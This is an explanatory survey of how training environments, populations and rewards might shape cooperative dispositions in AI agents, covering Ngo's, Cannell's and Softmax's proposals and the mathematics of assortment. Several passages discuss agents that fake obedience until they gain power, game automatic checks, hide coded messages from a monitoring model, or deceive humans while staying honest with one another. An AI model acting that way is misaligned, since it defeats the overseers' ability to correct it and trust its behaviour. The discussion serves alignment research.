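# Shaping Cooperative Dispositions in AI Agents Through Training Environments and Populations

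## Rewards, environments and populations as ways to shape an agent

Multi-agent training means teaching several AI agents at once in a shared world. Researchers have used it for decades to build strong players of games such as backgammon and Go. Some now propose using it to give agents a lasting tendency to cooperate. Under these proposals, the designer chooses whom the agent meets, what others can see and punish, and how varied its partners are, instead of writing cooperation into its score. If cooperating earns a higher score in that world, the agent should learn to cooperate, and it may continue to do so elsewhere. Whether it does matters for *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system act dependably as the people responsible for it intend, including in situations it never met in training.

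### Learning from reward

Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The learner is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each step the agent observes some or all of the environment and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a number, the *reward*. The *reward function* is the rule that produces this number. The agent's *policy* assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent observes. Training adjusts the policy, usually by changing the weights of a neural network, to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, write that total as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At a γ of 0.99, a reward a hundred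 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

Nothing in this procedure refers to anyone else's good. The learner treats another agent in the same environment, a *co-player*, as one more part of its surroundings. Du and colleagues sort shared environments by how the agents' rewards relate. Co-players may all receive one common reward, as a team does. Their rewards may sum to zero, so that one agent's gain is another's loss. Or each may have its own reward that partly agrees and partly conflicts with the others', a case known as mixed motives. Team members have trouble coordinating, but none gains by acting against the team. With mixed motives, an agent can gain at its co-players' expense, and nearly all the work on cooperative dispositions concerns this case. Because co-players are also learning, each agent's environment keeps changing, and a policy that earned high rewards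 early in training may earn low ones later.

### Social dilemmas, from one choice to a course of action

A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. These are the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in the 1980s, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

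| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection scores higher either way, and the column player can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Neither player needs to believe the other is rational, since each needs to know only its own payoffs. A learning agent can reach the same result without reasoning. If it plays single rounds against partners whose choices do not depend on its own, defection scores higher against every partner, so training moves its policy toward defection.

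Repeating the game can change this, because a partner who remembers earlier rounds can respond to them. Take Tit for Tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. Against it, a player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, while a player who always cooperates gets 3 each time. Their totals are equal at 6 after two rounds, and the cooperator leads by 9 to 7 after three. So cooperating earns more on average if the players are likely enough to meet again. The players must also be uncertain when the game will end. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. In practice, people playing long games of known length tend to cooperate until the last few rounds. Even with an uncertain end,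 repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the best reply to a partner who always defects is still to defect every time.

Many dilemmas involve more than two parties. In a *public goods game*, each player holds some tokens and decides whether to put them into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each and the pot doubles. If everyone contributes, each ends with 20. If one holds back, that player ends with 25 and the others with 15. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. Each contributed token returns half a token to its giver but yields two for the group. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is greater than one and smaller than the number of players.

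A shared pasture or fishery poses a related problem, in which people are tempted to take too much. It differs from the public goods game in a way that matters to anyone trying to design the dilemma away. In the public goods game, a player gains the same amount by not contributing, whatever the others do (5 tokens in the example). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that on the pasture, most of the benefit of other people's restraint goes to those who keep grazing, so the temptation grows as others cooperate more.

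In all these games cooperation is a single move, but real cooperation usually takes longer and requires some skill. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) moved the dilemma into small video-game worlds where agents must learn both whether to cooperate and how. In Gathering, two agents walk around a grid and pick up apples worth one point each, which grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits take the other agent out of play for a while. Firing earns no points and is useful only for leaving the shooter alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and when one of them touches it, each wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there.

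No single step in such a game is "cooperate". The team therefore applied the label to whole policies. They measured how often an agent fired its beam, or how often it hunted alone, and classed policies below one threshold as cooperative and above another as defecting. They then paired policies of the two kinds, let them play, and averaged the rewards to fill in a two-by-two table like the one above. The game is a *sequential social dilemma* if the table meets the usual conditions:

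- mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
- mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited;
- there is a motive to defect, either greed (exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with it) or fear (defecting against a defector pays more than cooperating with it).

Most of the Gathering settings that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, and so were some Wolfpack settings. Yet agents learned the two games very differently. In Gathering, defection takes more skill, because hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples in peace. In Wolfpack, cooperation takes more skill, because the wolves have to converge on the prey together. A payoff table cannot show this difference. Researchers have since built larger collections of such games. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) check that each game in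 *SocialJax* is a true dilemma by plotting what cooperators and defectors earn as the number of other cooperators changes.

### Four things a designer can set

The designer of a training run can change the agent's *reward function*, for instance by adding points for helping. The designer can also change the *environment*, including its rules, its resources, what agents can observe and which tasks they face. A third choice is the *population*, which covers the co-players an agent trains with and how the designer matches them. The fourth is the *learning rule*, meaning the algorithm and its settings, such as network size, the amount of past experience it trains on and the discount factor. People tend to forget the learning rule when they ask why a group of agents became cooperative or hostile. The 2017 experiments varied all four except the population, which was always two agents learning side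 by side.

| What the team increased | What kind of setting it is | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before apples grow back | Environment | More firing | – |
| Time out of play after two hits | Environment | More firing | – |
| Bonus for a joint catch | Reward | – | More joint hunting |
| Distance within which both wolves earn the reward | Environment and reward | – | More joint hunting |
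| Discount factor | Learning rule | More firing | More lone hunting |
| Stored experience | Learning rule | Less firing | Less lone hunting |
| Network size | Learning rule | More firing | Less lone hunting |

In Gathering, more patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, fired more often. The repeated prisoner's dilemma would suggest the opposite, because an agent that cares about the future has a reason to cooperate when its partner can retaliate. Patience probably had a different effect in Gathering because the benefit of a hit comes later, when the agent can collect apples without interference. Network size had opposite effects in the two games, likely because they differ in which option takes more skill, and a larger network is better at learning the harder one. So a designer who finds an environment in which one learner cooperates cannot assume that a more capable learner will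 cooperate there too.

Leibo and colleagues call both Wolfpack settings environment parameters, but the joint-catch bonus is a reward, and the capture distance determines who gets the points. Many other methods called environmental also change the reward, sometimes through a rule as small as a penalty for being hit. The two overlap because, as Clune (2019) notes in *AI-GAs*, making a learning environment includes making the reward function that defines success in it. The apple delay in Gathering is a cleaner example of an environmental change, since it changes only how many apples are available and not what each one is worth. Anyone who claims that an environment produced cooperation therefore needs to state exactly which settings the designer chose, including the rewards.

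### Behaviour, strategy and disposition

"The agents learned to cooperate" can mean at least three things. It may describe a *behaviour* observed in one setting, such as two agents picking apples for a whole episode without firing at each other. This is weak evidence about the agents, because the setting may explain it. In the 2017 experiments, when apples grew back too fast for one agent to collect them all, even the most patient agents did not learn to fire, because removing a rival gained them nothing.

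The word "cooperative" may describe a *strategy*, a rule for responding to what others do, such as Tit for Tat. Behaviour alone often isn't enough to identify the strategy behind it. If Tit for Tat plays against a player that cooperates unconditionally, both cooperate in every round, so the match record shows no difference between them. They would behave differently only after someone defected.

"Cooperative" may also describe a disposition, a tendency to cooperate across many situations, including ones absent from training. An agent could play the repeated prisoner's dilemma perfectly and still take everything it can when the task is to share computer time. Alignment needs a disposition, and the only way to detect one is to change the agent's partners and setting. Melting Pot, a set of test scenarios that preceded SocialJax, measures how well agents do with social partners they have not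 met before. Du and colleagues say such an agent should cooperate with strangers who reciprocate, resist those who try to exploit it, and adapt when strangers follow unfamiliar conventions. They regard exposing the agent to sufficiently diverse behaviour during training as a core difficulty in achieving this, and that exposure depends on the training population.

### Training that produces its own challenges

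In the experiments so far, a person picked each setting by hand. Two proposals from 2019 would leave much of that work to the training process. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) starts from the game of Go. A person alone at the board, trying to surround as much territory as possible, would do best to line the edge with stones, and would then have nothing left to learn. With an opponent, the same board has occupied millions of people for millennia. An *autocurriculum* is a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another in this way. When one agent changes its strategy, the other's best response changes too, and once the other learns that response, the first agent has a new problem. The reward function can stay fixed at "win" while what winning requires keeps changing, so the behaviour that emerges depends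 less on the stated reward and more on who else is learning. The AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument about emergent incentives rests on a similar idea.

Cooperation can create challenges too. A group that overuses a common resource may develop a way of penalising those who take too much. But penalising takes effort, and each member would rather leave it to the others, which creates another social dilemma over who does the policing. Leibo and colleagues suspect that this never quite ends, because resolving one dilemma leads to another. They also concede that an autocurriculum may go nowhere. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the learners can cycle through the same strategies forever. The usual remedy is to train against a large and varied set of past opponents as well as the latest one, so that the learners don't forget what they learned earlier.

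Clune's *AI-generating algorithms* aim to produce general AI automatically. They would learn the network's architecture, learn the learning algorithm, and generate the environments, which Clune considers the hardest and least studied part. Clune argues that competition between learners is not enough because the world around them stays fixed, and no amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. In POET, an early attempt at generating environments, a simulated robot learns to cross an obstacle course. Once it does well enough, the algorithm makes a slightly altered copy of the course. The algorithm keeps this new course only if it is neither too hard for every robot in the population nor too easy for any, and puts a copy of the best robot there to learn. Robots also move between courses, and a newcomer often gets past an obstacle that had stopped the robot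 already there.

Such a system still relies on the designer's reward. Each robot earns points for crossing quickly, and something must decide which courses are worth generating. Clune considers the environment generator's goal a wide-open question, and suggests favouring environments where earlier learning helps and there is still something to learn. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), researchers have since built systems that continually generate varied and increasingly complex artifacts, as well as agents that rewrite their own code, though those agents mostly improve at coding tasks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that agents that both compete and cooperate are a natural source of new tasks.

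If interaction among learners does more to shape agents, a designer can encourage cooperation without having to specify it, but has less control over the result. Clune warns that a competitive simulated world could produce violence, jealousy or deception because those traits help an agent survive there, and that the researcher might not notice that the incentives favoured them. If ruthless competition produced capable AI faster, or people merely believed that it did, some organisations would have a motive to use it despite the risk.

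## The proposals and the reasoning behind them

In 2020 Richard Ngo wrote a sequence of six posts, *Shaping safer goals*, on what safety researchers could do if autocurricula turned out to be the route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Ngo calls the posts "speculative brainstorming" and reports no experiments, but argues step by step for shaping an agent's motives through the world it trains in.

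### What the reward leaves out

Ngo assumes that when many agents train together in a rich world, they will develop their most intelligent behaviour without being directly rewarded for it. For example, agents that earn points by competing for virtual food may work out how objects in their world move, invent a way to communicate, or form coalitions. The designer gave no points for these skills and may not have foreseen them. Ngo's model is human evolution, in which selection favoured survival and reproduction for a very long time and produced general abilities that now let people learn modern jobs in a few years.

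A designer could add a second reward that penalises bad behaviour, but someone would have to decide what counts as bad in a world whose tasks exist only to build general skills. Taking virtual food from a rival may be a harmless move in a game or the start of a dangerous habit, and the game provides no basis for deciding which.

The designer might instead leave the agents' motives alone until the end and then correct them by fine-tuning, a short final round of training on the real job. Ngo thinks that would be too late. Suppose the long training rewarded gathering resources in almost every situation, so the agent now pursues resources for their own sake. Its developers then fine-tune it to be a chief executive who doesn't hoard them. The fine-tuning might remove the goal, or the agent might keep it and work out that it can gather the most resources in the long run by pretending to obey until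 it has more power. Either way, it would look like a good chief executive. Ngo expects the agent to pretend, because that takes only one more inference, while removing the goal means undoing something that training reinforced for a very long time.

An analogy with human drives, which are hard to train away, supports this. The analogy applies most directly to agents trained in competition with one another, and less directly to language models, which learn from human text before they learn from reward. In 2020 Ngo thought that GPT-3, an early large language model, came closest to the pattern of long general training followed by a little fine-tuning, but wasn't sure it made sense to speak of its motivations.

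If late correction is unreliable, the designer has to shape motives during the long training phase. Ngo's first suggestion is to put people, or characters standing in for them, inside the training world to give the agent commands, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The commands should often go against what the agent already tends to do, so that only obedience is reliably rewarded. They needn't be things anyone wants done, and some could even be things people would object to in the real world, because the aim is to teach obedience in general rather than any particular task.

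Readers of the posts pointed out several ways this could go wrong. One imagined telling a population of simulated agents to jump and keeping those that stay off the ground longest. The survivors would be agents that leap off cliffs or climb trees, because training selects for passing the automatic check, whether or not the agent did what was meant. Ngo replied to a related question that obedience means following the spirit of an instruction and not just its wording. That makes the goal clearer, but the automatic check would still have to recognise when an agent had done so. A modern language model could judge this much better than any program available in 2020, though the agents would then learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

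The same reader pointed out that if all the agents obey human instructions, one agent can gain by faking them, for example by ordering the others to hand over food. Agents would come to distrust any instruction that didn't match the exact format of the human ones they knew, and might then ignore a real person who phrased an order in an unfamiliar way.

The agent could also learn to obey only as a means to other goals. If it already pursues survival and resources, it can earn the reward by inferring that following orders gets it both. This is the same shortcut the chief executive could take, but earlier in training. Ngo agreed that this was a concern but answered that timing should help. Fine-tuning a chief executive is like starting the new task 99% of the way through training, while teaching obedience could start at perhaps 20%. Designers can also write commands that conflict with the agent's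 early motives, which is hard to do when the task is running a company. Both measures make the shortcut less likely, but neither rules it out, because an agent that obeys for later gain will also carry out unwelcome commands if the penalty for refusing is large enough.

### The planner and the worker

Ngo's more distinctive proposal is to change who knows what in the training world. It starts from one model of how human altruism evolved, in which altruism spreads through assortment, meaning that cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. People bring this about by recognising kin, watching how others behave and passing on what they see. Ngo argues that understanding these mechanisms lets us identify changes to the ancestral world that would have made people more altruistic. If our ancestors could have seen directly into each other's minds, cooperating would have been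 easier and more beneficial. If they had often cooperated with many other species, people today would probably care about more of them.

Ngo calls these examples only intuition pumps, too fragile to be a plausible path to safe AGI. Ngo expects that it would be much easier to get cooperation by making each agent's reward depend partly on the rewards of others. This is a large concession, because a leading advocate of shaping agents through their environment expects reward specification to be better at producing cooperation itself.

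Ngo goes further because agents with shared rewards would still have a use for resources, which help them benefit others as well as themselves. Unless every task is purely cooperative, they will also earn rewards for beating rivals. Ngo wants agents that care only about fulfilling the goals of others.

The proposed design has two roles. The *planner* receives detailed written instructions for a task too complicated for it to do alone. The *worker* earns the same reward as the planner but never sees the instructions. It gets only short commands and feedback from the planner, so it has to attend to them. The training process then varies almost everything else:

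- The tasks range very widely, so that the worker learns the general skill of inferring what a planner wants.
- The planner's instructions and reward change within an episode, so that a worker that guesses the goal early and stops listening does badly.
- Each worker trains with many planners, so that it doesn't learn to obey one in particular.

If the task is to build a bridge and the instructions change halfway through to taking it apart, a worker that has come to value finished bridges loses reward, and so does one that spends the episode stockpiling timber. For any unwanted goal the worker might pick up, pursuing it should earn less reward than following the planner in at least one environment. The burden of spotting each bad motive moves from a human overseer to whatever process generates the environments. Planner and worker together may be very effective at pursuing goals, but Ngo hopes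 that each will be safe when used alone.

This variation does not rule out a worker that pursues the reward itself and obeys only because the planner's commands are good evidence of how to get it. Such a worker does as well in every training environment as one that cares about obeying, and the two would behave differently only where commands stopped being the best route to reward. The design therefore guards better against fixed goals such as hoarding than against obedience as a means to reward.

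It also leaves open whom the worker will obey. Ngo worries that a worker might learn to obey a broad class of artificial agents but not humans, who are very different. The suggested remedy is adversarial training, which means deliberately searching for situations where the agent fails, in many settings. Some of these would include real people, but human time is too expensive for more than a small fraction of the training. One reader noted that two agents learning together also have no reason to keep to English. A worker that learned a private code would be no better at understanding people. A language model could penalise the planner for messages that don't read as English, but the planner could still hide a code in the first letter of each word.

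Ngo adds some conditions that should make obedience more useful. Workers sometimes do better by overriding a planner that sees and understands less than they do, but specialised workers that see little of the world rarely will. Cultural learning should also help, because agents that listen do better when most useful knowledge comes from others and is hard to work out alone. Designers can strengthen this effect by giving agents a permanent record that is easy to write to and read. Tasks that need large-scale coordination favour following a central planner, because acting alone achieves little. Other agents may also learn to punish disobedience, since it harms them too.

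These conditions all make the worker depend on others. But alignment is most urgent in the opposite case, when an AI system sees and knows more than the person instructing it. Ngo's own reasoning about specialisation implies that such a system would sometimes earn more by overriding that person.

### Ordering the training, and Ngo's later view

Another post in the sequence proposes training agents in the riskiest environments first. An agent would begin among competitors, then move to general tasks in large simulations, then to limited tasks such as games, and finally to answering questions. The assumption is that competition is needed mainly to get intelligence started, so an already capable agent could keep improving in safer settings. Language-model developers work in roughly the opposite order, from predicting text to acting on larger tasks.

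The plan also depends on dangerous traits from the competitive stage fading, and Ngo is very unsure that they would. Such fading would be in tension with the chief-executive argument that motives from early training survive later training. Ngo proposes finding the part of the network responsible for pursuing goals and removing it before the next stage. This might require only crude tools for inspecting networks, but it assumes that such a part is separate from the rest.

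In *AGIs as collectives*, also part of the sequence, Ngo asks whether many cooperating AIs would be less dangerous than one equally capable system. The group might be less single-minded if its members had different goals, but competition among them could also push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. Ngo leaves the comparison open and expects the answer to depend mainly on how the individual members are trained.

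Ngo's *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (January 2021) lists multi-agent training as one of the most likely ways to build AGI and one of the most dangerous. Like Clune, Ngo fears that competition produces traits such as deception, and thinks it may have done so in humans. Ngo also lists multi-agent training as a source of new safety techniques. The main example is work by Gillian Hadfield and others on how agents learn group norms. Ngo mentions selection for obedience only as a set of "tentative ideas".

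In the comments, a reader objected that honesty evolved among humans, so multi-agent training might produce it too. Another answered that honesty evolved because groups had ways for members to make binding commitments or to put liars at a disadvantage. Training a group of AIs together might recreate that pressure among them, but it would not affect how they treat people, so they could come out of training honest with each other and deceptive towards humans.

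### Testing for altruism in a simulated society

Ngo would use the training world to produce the right motive. Jacob Cannell, in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), would instead build the motive into the agent's design and use simulated worlds (*simboxes*) mainly to test whether the design works.

In Cannell's design, an agent starts out selfish, pursuing *empowerment*, which is roughly its ability to influence its own future. One formal version is the mutual information between an agent's actions and its later observations, which is high when different actions reliably lead to different outcomes. Cannell thinks an agent probably can't become generally intelligent without some drive of this kind, but that the drive is obviously dangerous because an agent that never outgrew it would keep accumulating resources and power. So the agent has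 to become altruistic by the time it matures. If it changes too early, it may not learn enough about the world or about others, and if it changes too late, the result may be a powerful selfish agent.

Cannell thinks an agent that lives among other intelligent agents will easily learn what they want, because it has to model their goals to predict them. The hard part is finding where the network stores that model, among billions of connections arranged by training, and making the modeled goals the agent's own. His solution, *correlation-guided proxy matching*, copies what he thinks happens in brains. Babies are born with a crude detector that responds to anything resembling a smiley face. The detector is active at the same moments as the much better face recognition that the brain learns later, and this correlation helps the brain connect the two. To get a similar detector for other agents'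 goals, developers could train some early agents in a simulated world, use inspection tools to find the circuits that model others' goals, trim the network down, and build the result into later agents.

In Cannell's scheme, the altruism comes from the agent's design. The simulated world provides other agents to learn about and situations in which to test the result. Cannell says simboxes evaluate agent architectures more than individual agents, but he also believes the learning environment is a very powerful tool for shaping the adult mind. If so, an architecture that produces altruists in a simbox might produce something else when its agents learn from different experiences, and passing the test would be weaker evidence than it seems.

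The tests put agents in situations where their choices affect others. Panels of people score how well each agent treats the rest, and narrow AI models learn to predict those scores so that the method can scale. The agents never receive the scores, so they can't learn to please the judges. But developers would still use the scores to choose which architectures to keep, which would create some pressure to look good.

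In the most ambitious version, agents grow up in a fantasy world, where they compete and cooperate until one of them gains decisive power. That agent can then either give up its own life to resurrect and permanently empower everyone else, or keep power permanently and leave them dead. The losing agents could also compare the worlds that different winners made and choose which one to come back to.

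The winner's choice is informative only if the winner doesn't suspect a test. Cannell would therefore raise the agents without any concept of computers or simulations, in a world where magic takes the place of technology. He worries more about religion than about escape, because an agent that expects judgement after death has a selfish reason to behave well. World-builders would have to write belief systems without moral judgement in the afterlife, and such systems seem to have been uncommon in human history.

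This requirement rules out today's leading models, which learn from internet text. Cannell warns against testing an agent that has learned from much of the internet and knows about simulations, because it could be hard to contain and its awareness could spoil the test.

A mostly sympathetic reviewer raised further doubts. A simulated village might reveal something like psychopathy, but not how an agent treats outsiders. An agent in a small, poor world might be less ambitious than it would be in ours. An agent with both real altruism and a drive to appear altruistic could pass the tests. Cannell agreed that the tests need enough other agents and enough variety among them, but thought the computation manageable because agents running in parallel can share most of their weights. He also argued that conquering the world would not in itself count as failure, since an aligned agent might take power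 to stop an unaligned one, and that what matters is what the agent does next. Much of the verdict would then depend on how an agent behaves after it takes power in a fictional world unlike the one where people would deploy it.

### How far a designer can steer

Cannell and Ngo both assume that a designer can predict roughly what kind of agent a given world will produce. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, examine that assumption for *open-ended search*, processes that keep producing new things without a fixed target. They distinguish three levels at which such a process has a goal. They use biological evolution as a test case, treating it as if someone had set it up to produce beneficial intelligence.

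| Level | What it is | In evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designer hopes to get, safety included | Beneficial general intelligence |
| Explicit incentives | The pressure that actually drives the search | Survival and reproduction |
| Agent incentives | What the resulting agents pursue | Hunger, sexual desire and other drives |

In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive nearly always translates the ideal objective directly, as when a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to the desired result. For example, a designer who hopes for cooperative agents might reward only food, in a world where groups that share do better. The resulting agents might share because they care about their partners, fear punishment, or have formed a habit, and their food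 totals might be the same in each case.

The gap between the levels also widens when circumstances change. Hunger encouraged our ancestors to get enough energy, yet in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Most safety researchers would see that as a warning, but Ecoffet and colleagues also see a benefit in the gap. They argue that love, justice and creativity depend on people not devoting themselves to reproduction, so much of what we value comes from humans outgrowing the incentive that produced them. Someone who wants creative agents may want them to outgrow their training incentives too, but agents that do so might also stop cooperating.

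The biological evidence is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape what an open-ended process has produced. This partly counters Ngo's pessimism about late correction, although 30 generations is much more than a brief adjustment, and the breeding didn't test for the kind of pretence Ngo fears. Interventions in whole ecosystems have often gone worse. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without affecting the problem they were meant to solve. Environment design is closer to releasing the toads than to breeding foxes, because it changes a world in the hope that its inhabitants will adapt well.

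Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy. They offer few confident recommendations, but they suggest experiments. One is to run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random seeds to see how much they diverge. If copies of the same population ended up with very different levels of cooperation, a designer couldn't rely on the starting conditions to produce cooperation. Another is to train agents in a rough simulation and test them in a more accurate one, as an easier substitute for moving them into the real world.

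Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, examine the same tension in newer systems, many of which use language models to decide what is worth exploring. They add that safety tests go out of date as a system's goals change. They also warn that agents with no wish to cause harm can get stuck where their incentives push them to harm others. So a designer who succeeds with each agent separately may still not get a safe group.

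### Obedience or shared goals

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 disagree with Ngo about what training should produce. Softmax, founded in San Francisco by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, rejects obedience as the goal. Its *scaling alignment* (2025) argues that control works only until the rules or the person in charge are wrong, which becomes more likely as the subordinate gets smarter. Control would then work best on weak AI, where people need it least. Softmax aims instead for *organic alignment*, in which members of a group come to share the goal of the group's flourishing, as cells do in a body. It trains agents by multi-agent reinforcement learning in simple game-like worlds. Small groups that learn to align are meant to form larger, more capable agents, which then learn to align with each other, and so on up to a scale that includes humans.

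Ngo's worker should have no goals apart from those of the people it serves, while Softmax wants agents that share a goal with people. The disagreement is partly about who should correct mistakes. A worker that only obeys will carry out a bad order, whereas an agent that shares a goal may refuse it. But that agent may also refuse a good order if it has misunderstood the goal, and people would have less power to overrule it.

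Shear accepts that organic alignment can fail. In an exchange recorded in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup focused on organic alignment*, he compares its failures to cancer and the failures of hierarchical control to coups. Each agent has to keep aligning itself, and any step can go wrong. Asked whether the arrangement is stable only if attackers don't have too large an advantage over defenders, Shear pointed to bodies, where cells generally try to stay aligned. But a body's cells carry nearly identical genes, which gives them a common interest that AI agents and humans lack. The mission statement doesn't explain what would replace that common interest. The company is still working on the question, and Softmax's *Writing* lists an October 2026 essay by Bloomin and Shear on where trust in AI systems comes from.

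The Metta AI simulation project tries to create such a common interest artificially. Its agents live in a grid world and share rewards to imitate family bonds and the choice of mates. The researchers want to see whether cooperation develops from these ties. Any cooperation they find will be partly due to the reward function, as Ngo expected when he said that changing the reward would be easier.

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen-3-14B, on a teacher model's cooperative reasoning and persuasive dialogue, then placed it as a "seed" among four untrained teammates. Cooperation rose from 24.8% to 62.2%, more than either the teacher model or Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved. If results like this hold up, a designer could improve a group's behaviour without training every member. But because the teammates received no training, the increase is evidence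 only of what the seed can persuade them to do while it is present, not that they have developed a lasting disposition to cooperate.

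## Selection and who gets to interact with whom

Ngo's agents would learn to cooperate from the rewards they receive. A designer can also change a population by selection, which means running many agents, copying those that score well and discarding the rest. The mix of agents then shifts towards whichever type leaves more copies, even if no individual agent learns anything. Helping others lowers a cooperator's own score, so selection removes cooperators unless they receive enough help in return, and how much they receive depends on whom they meet.

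### The arithmetic of assortment

Suppose agents meet in pairs. A cooperator gives up c points to give its partner b points, and a defector does nothing. If pairs form at random, both types receive the same amount of help on average, but only cooperators give up points to help. Defectors therefore score higher, and cooperation dies out even though all the agents would do better if all of them cooperated.

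Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population, a share p of whom cooperate. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)p, so its average score is b[r + (1 − r)p] − c. A defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − r)p, so its average score is b(1 − r)p. The cooperator's score minus the defector's is rb − c, so cooperation spreads when rb is greater than c.

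With b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed one third for cooperators to average more than defectors. If r is one half and a fifth of the population cooperates, a cooperator averages 0.8 and a defector 0.3. If r is only 0.2, the cooperator averages 0.08 and the defector 0.48. The share of cooperators, p, cancels out, so the threshold is the same whether cooperators are rare or common. A few cooperators can take over a population of defectors if r is high enough, but cooperation will decline even in a population almost entirely of cooperators if r drops below one third and selection continues.

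*Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* recounts Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza's study of this kind of assortative meeting. Their result has the same form as *Hamilton's rule*, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton derived for relatives in the 1960s. In that rule, r is relatedness, the probability that a gene copy from the helper and one from the recipient descend from the same ancestral copy. It is one half for full siblings and one eighth for cousins. At b = 3 and c = 1, a gene for helping siblings spreads, but a gene for helping cousins does not.

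Relatedness is only one way to make cooperators interact more with other cooperators, as Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) show with the public goods game in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*. Each contributor pays c to add b to a pot shared equally by all N players. Let e_C be the average number of contributors among a contributor's partners, and e_D the average number among a non-contributor's partners. A contributor earns (e_C + 1)b/N − c, and a non-contributor earns e_D b/N. Contributing therefore spreads when e_C − e_D is greater than cN/b − 1.

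In the four-player game with a doubled pot, each token costs 1 and adds 2 to the pot, so contributing spreads only if contributors have, on average, over one more contributor among their three partners than non-contributors do. If contributors meet only each other, they have three contributing partners and non-contributors have none, and contributing spreads whenever a token adds more to the pot than it costs. If every group contains exactly one contributor, contributors have no contributing partners and non-contributors have one. Contributors then earn less than non-contributors, even when a contributor's own share of the pot more than covers the cost.

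These numbers count cooperative acts whoever performs them, including unrelated partners and partners that cooperate only under certain conditions. Fletcher and Doebeli argue that even suicidal help could in theory evolve between individuals that are not genetically similar. Fletcher and Zwick (2006) point to an older generalisation of Hamilton's rule that covers conditional behaviour and unrelated partners in the same way. This is convenient for AI, since artificial agents have no genetic relatives. A designer only needs to ensure that cooperative agents receive more cooperation than others do. But Rosas (2010), in *Beyond inclusive fitness*, points out that this approach changes the meaning of altruism, because it counts reciprocity as a genuine case. The difference matters for alignment because an agent that helps because it tends to get help in return may stop when it gets none.

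### Five mechanisms, and some exceptions

Nowak (2006) starts from the position that natural selection opposes cooperation unless a specific mechanism is at work. He derives a simple rule for each of five such mechanisms.

| Mechanism | How help reaches cooperators | Cooperation can spread if | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatives help one another | b/c > 1/r, where r is relatedness | Relatedness is above one third |
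| Direct reciprocity | Partners meet again and repay | b/c > 1/w, where w is the chance of another meeting | That chance is above one third |
| Indirect reciprocity | Helpers earn a good reputation | b/c > 1/q, where q is the chance of knowing someone's reputation | That chance is above one third |
| Network reciprocity | Cooperators cluster among their neighbours | b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours | Each agent has fewer than three neighbours |
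| Group selection | Groups of cooperators outgrow other groups | b/c > 1 + n/m, for m groups of at most n members | The maximum group size is less than twice the number of groups |

*Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who describes the familiar mechanisms of cooperation as different ways of achieving "a tendency for like to accompany like". Families do this by favouring relatives, and reciprocators by shutting out defectors.

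Similarly, partner choice lets agents that can see who cooperates seek out cooperators and refuse everyone else. Biologists illustrate it with an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. This fails if some individuals grow the beard without helping, so partner choice needs a signal that defectors cannot easily fake. The designer of a training run can provide one because they have a record of everything each agent did.

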